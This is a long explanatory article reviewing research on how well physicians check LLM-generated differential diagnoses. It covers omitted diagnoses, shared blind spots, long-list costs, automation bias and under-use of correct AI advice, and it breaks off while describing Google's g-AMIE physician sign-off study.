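Checking the entries is easier for someone who knows the field. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists who used an LLM reported false content in 8 of 107 cases, including a heart muscle abnormality that did not appear in the imaging reports. The LLM often corrected itself when they objected. The cardiologists could report only the errors they noticed, so the true number may be higher.

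The order is harder to check because the numbers behind it are usually not shown. One case in the study by Feldman and colleagues was an aortic dissection in a patient who had had chest pain for three weeks. DXplain's knowledge base counted the long duration too heavily against dissection, so dissection did not make the top 25. To catch this error, a reviewer would have to know already that a dissection can cause symptoms for weeks, because DXplain offers explanations only for the diagnoses on its list.

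### Missing diagnoses

A missing diagnosis is harder to catch than a wrong one. If the list wrongly includes reflux, the doctor can read about it, compare it with the findings and cross it out. But reading the list more carefully won't reveal that dissection is missing. The doctor has to think of it independently, which is the task the software was supposed to help with.

People are also poor at noticing gaps. *Fault trees*, a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, found that people given branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail were largely insensitive to what the researchers had left out.

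Doctors show a similar tendency. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen to 59 hospital doctors. Half estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others received a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

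| Average probability | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Everything except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy | 50% | 69% |

The patient was the same, so the two figures in the bottom row should have matched. Doctors with the short list gave too little weight to the diagnoses it did not name, even though one of them was appendicitis, a well-known condition, so they judged gastroenteritis twice as likely as doctors with the longer list did. An LLM's list that stops after five diagnoses could likewise make those five look more probable than they are.

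Studies of AI-written clinical documentation suggest that omissions are also more common than invented information there. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on 147 AI summaries of patient records and reported missing information more often than invented information. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger evaluation of AI-written notes, covering 12,999 sentences, that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. Someone checking a summary can find the missing facts in the original record, but a doctor checking a differential has no document that contains the missing diagnosis.

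### Shared blind spots

How much a reviewer helps with omissions depends on whether the reviewer's gaps in knowledge match the tool's:

share of cases both miss = share the tool omits × share of those omissions the reviewer also misses

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool omits the correct diagnosis in 10% of cases. One reviewer would think of the missing diagnosis in 60% of those cases. Another, who tends to overlook the same rare conditions as the tool, would think of it in only 20%.

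| Out of 1,000 patients | Reviewer with different gaps | Reviewer with similar gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tool omits the diagnosis | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer thinks of it anyway | 60 | 20 |
| Both miss it | 40 (4%) | 80 (8%) |

An ordinary test of diagnostic skill might not distinguish these reviewers. Both could think of the right diagnosis in 600 of the 1,000 cases if the reviewer whose gaps are similar to the tool's did slightly better on the 900 cases that the tool gets right. With that reviewer, the hospital would need a tool that omits the right diagnosis half as often to reduce the share of cases that both miss to 4%.

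Physicians miss some, but not all, of the same diagnoses as LLMs. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five LLMs from 2023 and 2024 on 2,133 written cases. Without seeing the models' answers, physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases where an LLM had omitted it, depending on the model. Pooled lists from five physicians included the correct diagnosis in 78% of all cases and in 55% to 65% of those an LLM had missed. A physician is therefore a weaker safeguard than their overall accuracy suggests, but still a useful one. A second LLM would probably add less, because the models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong.

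*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians and five newer AI systems on 150 invented primary care cases in Polish, and found more overlap between their errors. Doctorina, a product from the company behind the study, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for physicians. The other four systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, scored between 67% and 79%. In eight cases, all five AI systems ranked a wrong diagnosis first, and in seven of those, so did every physician who saw the case. If the physicians' errors were unrelated to those of the AI systems, one would expect only two or three such cases.

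Eight is a very small number of cases, and they concern only the first diagnosis on each list, so the correct diagnosis may have appeared further down some of the lists. When every doctor and AI system disagrees with the answer key, the key may also be wrong or the case ambiguous.

One reason for the overlap is that some patients are hard for anyone to diagnose. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) compares this to a 1986 experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance predicts. Another possible reason is that LLMs have learned doctors' habits of thought from medical text.

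Doctors can add to the overlap by telling the model what they think. In an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, cited by Amoei and colleagues, the LLM gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor who types in a working diagnosis may therefore see it repeated in what looks like an independent second opinion.

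Diseases that both the AI and the clinician miss are hard to detect in records of routine use. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians saw an AI differential. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and went outside it in the rest. But if the AI and the clinician overlooked a disease and settled on the same wrong one, the visit counts as agreement. Measuring these shared misses requires an independent check of the final diagnosis and a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a comparison for its own cases.

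### The cost of long lists

Asking for more diagnoses can reduce omissions, but it can also add irrelevant diagnoses to the list. In *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994), Berner and colleagues tested four older programs, including DXplain and QMR, on 105 difficult cases. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, but on average only 19% to 37% of their suggestions were relevant. At those rates, a list of 20 contains about four to seven relevant diagnoses and at least 13 irrelevant ones.

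The lists were still useful to experts, because each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts accepted as relevant but had not thought of. The study concluded that the programs suit physicians who can use the relevant information and ignore the rest.

The results from Feldman and colleagues allow a more recent estimate of the reading involved. Each tool listed 25 diagnoses for each of the 36 cases, so reading all 25 instead of the first five adds 720 entries per tool.

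| With laboratory results | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 | DXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in first 5 | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| Correct diagnosis in first 25 | 23 | 21 | 26 |
| Extra entries to read per extra correct diagnosis | 72 | 55 | 60 |

The longer lists included many more of the correct diagnoses, but a doctor would have had to read 55 to 72 further entries to find each additional one. In GPT-4's top-five lists, one entry in 14 was the correct diagnosis. The study checked only for the correct diagnosis, so some of the other entries may have been reasonable possibilities. Even the longer lists omitted 10 to 15 of the 36 correct diagnoses.

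A better model can shorten the list without losing accuracy. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) gave 75 published hospital cases to two older models. GPT-3.5 listed 30 diagnoses per case, and its first three included the right one in 24% of cases. GPT-4 listed about 15, roughly as many as the physicians who had discussed the cases, and its first three included the right one in 42%, although the difference was not statistically significant.

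Reading a list of diagnoses is the least burdensome part of reviewing it, because some entries lead to tests. Suppose a tool adds ten diseases to a differential, each with a probability of 1%, and each disease has a test that detects 90% of patients with it and is negative in 95% of those without it. If doctors test 100 such patients for all ten diseases, about ten patients have one of them and the tests detect nine. The tests also produce about 50 false positives, so a positive result is right only about 15% of the time. A patient with none of the ten diseases has a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the tests' errors are independent), and each false positive may lead to another scan or a biopsy.

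A positive result from the same kind of test is much more likely to be correct when the disease is more likely. In the chest pain case, dissection has an 11% probability after both findings, and a positive result from a test this accurate would raise it to almost 70%. A reviewer who can tell an 11% candidate from a 1% candidate therefore spares patients many false alarms, but this takes the same judgment as ranking the list.

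Naming more diagnoses can lead to more tests. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% of the students recommended a CT scan of the head. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. The study does not show which rate was better for the patient. She was taking a steroid that weakens the immune system, so some of the extra scans might have been sensible.

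Extra tests can be worthwhile when the reason for them is specific. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians read chest X-rays and said whether they would order a CT scan. After an AI alert, the share of cases in which they would order one rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, mostly in patients who had a collapsed lung. But the alert pointed to something on the patient's own X-ray, and the twentieth entry on a differential may have much weaker support.

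More testing can also improve accuracy. Nori and colleagues found that ready-made LLMs correctly diagnosed 30% to 50% of the journal cases with little testing, and reached 70% to 79% only with extensive testing, which cost an estimated $4,000 to $7,900 per case. A model without the panel tended to order tests that were reasonable for its current list, rather than those that would most reduce the uncertainty. A reviewer therefore has to check both whether a proposed test fits a diagnosis on the list and whether it would change the diagnosis.

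An unlikely entry can also cause work after the review. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) placed unsupported diagnoses in synthetic AI-written notes and had other LLMs summarise the records. Of 14 diagnoses that reviewers confirmed as unsupported, 7 reappeared in the summaries. The reviewers rated 5 of those 7 as likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

### Recognising a diagnosis instead of recalling it

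The best argument that checking is easier than this is that people can recognise many things they cannot recall. A doctor who would never have thought of a disease may see its name and realise at once that it seems to fit, and a published article or a test can then show whether it does. If so, a reviewer needs much less expertise than someone writing the list from scratch.

Experiments support the first part of this argument. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), clinicians wrote a differential unaided and then revised it with an LLM. In 73 cases, they added the correct diagnosis only after using the LLM. The share of lists with the highest quality score rose from 29% to 49%. In a more recent randomised simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis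 among their first three in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it, after statistical adjustment.

*The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) gives an example. A woman with stomach cancer and heart failure has trouble breathing, and her doctor suspects pneumonia and worsening heart failure. She gets worse despite treatment for both. An LLM suggests lung damage from paclitaxel, her chemotherapy drug, which the doctor had not considered. The doctor did not need to recall this side effect, but still consults lung specialists before starting a steroid, and the patient recovers quickly.

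Recognition works best when the correct diagnosis is on the list, has distinctive features and has a decisive test. Dissection meets the last two conditions. If the LLM had listed it, just seeing the word might have reminded the doctor to compare the pulses, and a CT scan could have confirmed the diagnosis.

A doctor cannot recognise the correct diagnosis on a list that omits it. Negative tests for every listed disease would show that a diagnosis is missing but not which one, and a patient with a dissection may not survive the delay. Recognition also helps less with diseases that have no single decisive test, because the doctor must judge whether a pattern of findings fits.

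Citations help a doctor check general facts, such as whether paclitaxel can damage the lungs, but they cannot show that it has done so in this patient. They can also be false. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review from November 2026, lists fabricated citations among the known errors of LLMs and warns that users may accept fluent answers when they lack the expertise or time to verify them.

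Doctors can also mistake a wrong suggestion for the right diagnosis. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) studied junior specialists who made a diagnosis and then saw an AI system's suggestions. They corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses, depending on the doctor. They also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, though every specialist did better overall with the AI.

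AHRQ warns that once an AI has offered a reasonable diagnosis, clinicians may be less likely to consider rarer ones. Easily recognising a disease on the list could therefore make it harder for them to notice that another is missing.

### Reviewers who lack knowledge, information or time

Doctors are most likely to ask for help when a case is outside their expertise, which is also when they are least able to check the answer. Hunton and colleagues call this a potential "blind leading the blind" scenario. In their example, an emergency medicine trainee has a patient with weeks of fevers, joint pains and a rash. The trainee asks an LLM for a differential because the pattern is unfamiliar, and for the same reason cannot easily tell whether the list is complete.

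Hunton and colleagues also argue that a fluent, confident answer can remove a doctor's sense of uncertainty without resolving the problem. Doctors normally become more alert when something about a case feels wrong, and they may lose that warning. A doctor who consults an LLM in private also does not see a colleague look doubtful. This is a theoretical argument rather than a measured effect. The article does cite contrary evidence that clinicians are generally good at recognising when a problem is at the limits of their expertise, which helps them decide when to consult a specialist even if they cannot find the omission themselves.

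Even an expert may lack the information needed to judge an output. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) defines "oversight asymmetry" as cases in which someone is responsible for checking an AI's output but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do it properly. The paper's evidence comes from Reddit discussions, only seven of which were mainly about AI in documentation or communication, and includes no measurements of diagnosis.

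In one discussion, a rehabilitation clinician received a well-written AI discharge summary from another hospital. It listed the patient's new drugs, including an anticonvulsant, but not why the patient was taking them or whether there had been a seizure. The clinician could see that the reasoning was missing but could not supply it. A doctor who reviews a differential without having seen the patient could have the same difficulty. If the notes do not mention the pulses in both arms, the reviewer cannot tell whether the pulses were equal or nobody checked them.

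Checking does not always cancel out the time saved. Another clinician in the Reddit discussions always read the AI's summaries of patient records, checked the details and added what was missing, and still estimated that the tool had at least halved the time the work took. Several others valued links from each statement to its source note. These links speed up checking what a summary contains, but they do not show what it leaves out.

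A small pilot had a less favourable result. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an LLM drafted 24 reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. Three physicians reviewed each draft on a page that also showed charts of the patient's data. They rated the drafts 4.86 out of 10, where 5 meant as good as their own reports, and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. There was a minor concern about one report, and none had a safety-critical problem.

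Even so, the physicians did not feel they had saved time. Their average rating for time saved was 4.79, where 5 meant no difference from writing the report themselves. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox", in which physicians check every statement, however good the draft is, because they are responsible for all of it. But the pilot did not test this explanation or time the reviews, and the three physicians' average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 5.38. The pilot also concerned documentation, not diagnosis. Checking a differential could well be harder, because a doctor cannot find a missing disease by comparing the list with a chart.

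Following the advice for safe use also limits how much time an LLM can save in diagnosis. Barish and colleagues recommend that doctors think through the diagnosis and summarise the case before consulting the LLM, then verify its claims, reconcile the two lists and spend 60 seconds reflecting on the differences. A doctor who follows this advice does all the usual work as well as these extra steps. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to an LLM spent an average of 519 seconds on each case, compared with 565 for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

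## What doctors do with correct and incorrect suggestions

Doctors can go wrong by accepting an AI's bad suggestion or by ignoring a good one. Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. Under-using correct advice gets less attention but can lead to more diagnostic errors.

### Good advice that doctors do not use

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the trial of 50 physicians that found no clear saving of time, mainly tested accuracy. The participants were 26 attending (fully trained) physicians and 24 residents from family, internal and emergency medicine. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either conventional resources alone or GPT-4 as well, and gave each an hour for up to six written cases. Experts who did not know the assignments scored the differential, the findings for and against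 each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial did not show that access helped. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

The physicians would therefore have scored much higher if they had copied GPT-4's answers. The trial does not show why they scored lower than GPT-4. A doctor may not have consulted GPT-4 on a given case, may have asked a question that produced a poorer answer, or may have rejected a correct diagnosis. Part of the gap may be unrelated to diagnostic accuracy, because the score also rewards listing evidence for and against each disease, which LLMs tend to do thoroughly.

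A later trial in Pakistan found a much larger benefit than the 2024 trial. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed a similar set of cases after training in how to use LLMs. Those with access to an LLM scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. Training may explain the larger benefit, but the trial could not test this because both groups were trained. The physicians without an LLM also scored far below their counterparts in the earlier trial, which left more room for improvement. Even after training, the physicians who used the LLM scored 11.5 points lower than the LLM alone.

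Other studies find that a doctor working with an AI does not reliably outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies with a similar conclusion. It attributes the problem partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate.

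### Whether assistance lengthens or improves the list

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, published in its final form in *Nature* in 2025, shows in more detail which suggestions doctors take from an LLM. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult published cases, with two assigned to each case. Both first listed possible diagnoses unaided. One then revised the list using search engines and standard references, while the other could also use AMIE, a Google LLM adapted for diagnosis.

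| Across 302 cases | Search | AMIE and search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis added | 37 | 73 |
| Correct diagnosis dropped | 12 | 11 |
| Correct diagnosis in first ten of final list | 44.5% | 51.8% |
| Correct diagnosis first on final list | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Median number of entries (6 when unaided) | 7 | 8 |

Raters judged the lists written with AMIE to be more comprehensive and more appropriate than those written with search alone. The average list also grew from 6.4 to 7.6 entries. Across all the cases, the lists gained about 350 entries and a net 62 correct diagnoses, or one for about every six extra entries. In the study by Feldman and colleagues, lengthening a tool's list from 5 entries to 25 added only one correct diagnosis for every 55 to 72 extra entries. The comparison favours AMIE, because entries near the top of a list are more likely to be right and clinicians could also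 replace entries, but extra length alone is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

Clinicians using AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first about as often as those using search, so AMIE did more to keep them from omitting the correct diagnosis than to help them choose between candidates.

These clinicians also missed some correct diagnoses that AMIE could make. On its own, AMIE included the correct diagnosis in its top ten in 59.1% of cases, so in at least 7% of cases it could list the correct diagnosis when the assisted clinician's final list did not. The clinicians typed about three short questions per case, and some may never have seen AMIE's best list.

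### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a second trial in Pakistan, conducted in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. To measure automation bias, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations given to the other half.

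| Average over all six cases | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the differences in those cases were about twice as large (28 and 37 points). According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been even larger.

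It is unclear what kinds of error the physicians saw. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes them only as "subtle yet clinically significant" and identifiable by trained doctors. It gives no examples and does not specify whether any error was an omission.

The scoring would also have made the effect of an omission hard to detect. The Lahore University of Management Sciences trial awarded 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative, and 1 for each plausible diagnosis in a list of three. A physician who correctly put heart attack first but did not consider dissection would lose few points. The trial therefore mainly tests whether bad advice changes a doctor's first choice. An April 2025 registration of the same trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), allotted only 2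 points to the top diagnosis, which would have given the rest of the list more weight.

Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. An older randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues included a baseline without AI. Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% at baseline, rose by 2.9 points with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Explanations of the biased model's predictions did not significantly reduce the harm.

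### Lists that omit a rare blood disease

The most relevant experiment on omissions is *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It tested 28 doctors at a hospital in Chengdu, seven from each of four groups: doctors who had finished residency, attending physicians in other fields, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists. Each doctor read the admission records of five patients with rare blood diseases and diagnosed each patient unaided, again after seeing a list of ten diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning.

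Doctors' scores rose significantly when they saw the list, and the reasoning added no significant further gain. The two groups without specialist training improved, but the haematologists, who had started with higher scores, did not improve significantly. With the list, the groups' scores no longer differed significantly, although seven doctors per group is too few to show that the gap had closed.

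The errors in this study were the model's own omissions, and the researchers called an output "biased" if it left out the correct diagnosis. The odds that a doctor's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times as high after an incomplete list as after a complete one, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio runs from 6 to 5,868, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

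That odds ratio combines two different outcomes. An incomplete list may fail to help a doctor who had not thought of the disease, or it may lead a doctor who had the right diagnosis to abandon it, leaving them worse off than without the LLM. Yu and colleagues report that performance sometimes declined, but the pooled figure does not show how often. The odds ratio is good evidence that doctors rarely find a missing diagnosis for themselves, but weak evidence that an incomplete list makes their diagnoses worse.

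The doctors also gave incomplete lists much lower ratings, but they rated each list only after learning the true diagnosis, so the low ratings don't show that they had already noticed the gap.

In a separate test on 158 admission records, the best model included the correct diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 70.3% of cases. Models tended to do worst on patients whom the admitting doctors had also struggled to diagnose, which is the overlap in errors described in the previous section. The correlation between the doctors' scores and the models' top-10 accuracy was 0.57. There were exceptions in both directions, including patients whose disease the doctor diagnosed correctly but the LLM left out.

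### Both mistakes in the same doctors

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both under-use and automation bias, again with natural errors. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM-based tool that retrieves and cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

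The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 473 | 467 |
| Correct | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Correct | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

If the physicians had always copied CORA, they would have been right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more than they were. They would have reached 94.0% if they had kept every correct answer of their own and adopted every correct suggestion. They fell short of 94.0% by 84 decisions. In 61 of these, they rejected a correct suggestion, and in 17 they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. In the other six, they changed a correct answer even though it matched CORA's suggestion.

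The physicians therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers to under-use as to automation bias. This difference arose mostly because CORA was usually right, so they had many more chances to refuse good advice than to accept bad advice. They made the two mistakes at about the same rate, refusing 36% of the suggestions that would have corrected them and accepting 35% of those that would have misled them.

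Citations seemed to affect how often physicians followed both correct and incorrect suggestions. When physicians judged that CORA's sources supported its answer, they adopted 77% of its useful corrections, compared with 34% when they found no support. When CORA was wrong and the physicians had been right, they kept their own answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where the sources seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of the 25 where they didn't.

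Chanda and colleagues consider this a safety risk, since a citation that only looks supportive could mislead a doctor. But the study does not establish that the citations caused the change. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Randomly assigning which answers carry citations would separate these explanations.

### Who gains and who is misled

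Evidence that less experienced users gain most predates LLMs. In *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation*, Friedman and colleagues (1999) had medical students, residents and faculty physicians diagnose difficult cases before and after using QMR or a similar program, ILIAD. The share of their lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5% to 45.4%, and the students benefited most.

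Inexperienced doctors are also more vulnerable to bad advice, though it misleads experienced doctors too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, so the radiologists may have deferred more than they usually would to a new tool.

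The doctors who gain most from correct suggestions may therefore also lose most from incorrect ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes this argument about junior doctors and AI alerts. It also concludes that experience is not a sufficient safeguard, which is consistent with the mammography results.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If this applies to differentials, doctors would rely most on the lists that are hardest to check, such as those that include an unfamiliar rare disease.

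The newest trial on rare diseases found no clear effect of experience. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to use internet search alone or with RaDaR, an LLM trained on rare-disease cases. The 76 physicians who completed the trial worked in neurology, internal medicine or paediatrics, and each diagnosed five cases.

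| | Internet search (40 physicians) | Search and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before assistance | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy with assistance | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| High confidence, as a share of wrong diagnoses | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21 percentage points over search without measurably adding time. The gain did not differ significantly with experience, but the physicians had a median of only four years in practice, so the trial had limited power to compare beginners with experienced physicians.

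The physicians with RaDaR were also much more confident when they were wrong. Confident errors (the last two rows of the table combined) made up about 33% of all diagnoses with RaDaR and 20% with search alone, even though physicians with RaDaR made fewer errors in total. Confident errors are especially dangerous for a patient with a rare disease, because a doctor who feels sure is less likely to order another test or refer the patient to a specialist. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether this happened, and they describe the confidence analysis as exploratory.

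### Biased advice and base-rate neglect

None of these trials tested a tool that systematically favours common or rare diseases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* did, but with members of the public rather than doctors. The 46 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom, rated their own medical expertise at 2.85 out of 7 on average. They read that colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue is very rare in Europe. They then judged which of the three diseases each of 120 invented patients had, both before and after seeing an AI's advice. The patients' symptoms could fit any of the three.

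For half of the patients, the advice came from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. For the other half, it came from a model whose training data was about 90% dengue, so it suggested dengue far too often. The researchers selected the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time, so any difference in how people responded came from the pattern of errors rather than their number.

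| | Balanced model | Model skewed towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

Participants seem to have noticed that the skewed model kept suggesting dengue, and they discounted its advice even when it was right. The advice still pushed them towards dengue, and as the session went on they chose dengue more often even before seeing the model's suggestion.

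This skew is the reverse of common-condition bias. Doctors using a tool that suggests heart attack too often might likewise ignore its correct suggestions and still come to expect heart attacks, but the experiment did not test that. Doctors also know more about prevalence than these participants did. The balanced set contained the three diseases in about equal numbers, unlike the real population, so participants could ignore the stated base rate, answer dengue, and still be correct.

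### How far the experiments resemble practice

The errors planted in these studies are much more frequent than most real ones. In the Lahore trial, the physicians given flawed advice received it in half of their cases. The proportion was the same in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 test of a warning signal. In the mammography study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong.

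A tool's error rate can determine whether it appears helpful or harmful, even if doctors respond to its suggestions in the same way. Suppose that unaided doctors are right in 700 of 1,000 cases and that the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. Suppose also that, like the dermatologists, they adopt 64.3% of useful corrections and give up 35.4% of their correct answers when the AI is wrong.

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost | Net change |
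|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 189 | 5 | +184 |
| 10% | 174 | 25 | +149 |
| 50% | 96 | 124 | −28 |

With these figures, AI advice improves average accuracy as long as the AI is wrong less than about 44% of the time. A trial in which the AI is wrong in half the cases can measure how susceptible doctors are to bad advice, but not whether the tool would help or harm patients overall. How often doctors defer to the AI may also change with its error rate. Doctors who almost never see a tool fail may check it less and so give up more than 35.4% of their correct answers.

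*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports how pathologists responded to real, infrequent AI errors. They made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them. The final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those cases, but this overstates automation bias because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 changed from correct to incorrect, while 477 of all the assisted diagnoses changed from incorrect to correct.

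The pathologists were not unusually resistant to bad advice. Without AI, they had been right in at most 39 of the 120 cases that the AI got wrong. They switched to the AI's wrong prediction in 12 of those, or at least 31%, compared with 35% among the dermatologists. The total harm was small because the AI was rarely wrong, and when it was, the pathologists had usually been wrong too.

Agreement with a wrong suggestion is a poor measure of automation bias unless researchers know what the doctor would have done alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* addressed this by generating suggestions in every consultation but showing them in only some. Thirteen family physicians carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of cases if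 they could see the suggestion and 39% if they could not, after statistical adjustment. The 17-point difference estimates the AI's influence, but it was not statistically significant.

In AMIE, CORA and the Chengdu study, doctors committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may also make the results too reassuring. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred more when they saw an LLM's recommendation first, as a busy doctor may well do in practice.

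Written cases also leave out much of the work of diagnosis. Physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues had about 10 minutes per case, and those in the Lahore trial had 12 or 13. Someone had already selected the findings, so a doctor who doubted the advice could not go back and feel the pulses in both arms. The patient also could not return the next day with new symptoms that exposed the mistake. These limits could make doctors look better or worse at catching errors than they are on a ward.

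The largest gap in the evidence is how doctors respond when the AI omits a rare diagnosis. Multiple-choice questions such as those used with CORA cannot test this, because the correct answer is always on the screen. The Chengdu study included real omissions, but they tended to occur in the harder cases, so it cannot separate the effect of an incomplete list from the difficulty of the case. A more informative trial would randomise the list. In the chest pain case, some doctors would see a list that includes dissection, others the same list without it, and a third group would work without AI. The researchers would then count how many in each group ordered the CT scan.

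## Physician sign-off in practice and in law

In most trials so far, a doctor diagnosed the case and could consult the AI or ignore it. Under physician sign-off, the AI questions the patient and drafts the diagnosis, and a doctor must approve the draft before it reaches the patient. Sign-off protects patients only if the doctor can recognize a bad draft.

### Google's g-AMIE study

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested sign-off with g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed AMIE". This version of Google's diagnostic LLM may question patients but may not give them individual medical advice. The process has four steps:

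1. g-AMIE takes the patient's history by text chat. It forms a provisional differential, asks questions that would separate the candidates, and ends with a summary for the patient to correct. A separate LLM agent screens every reply and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation.
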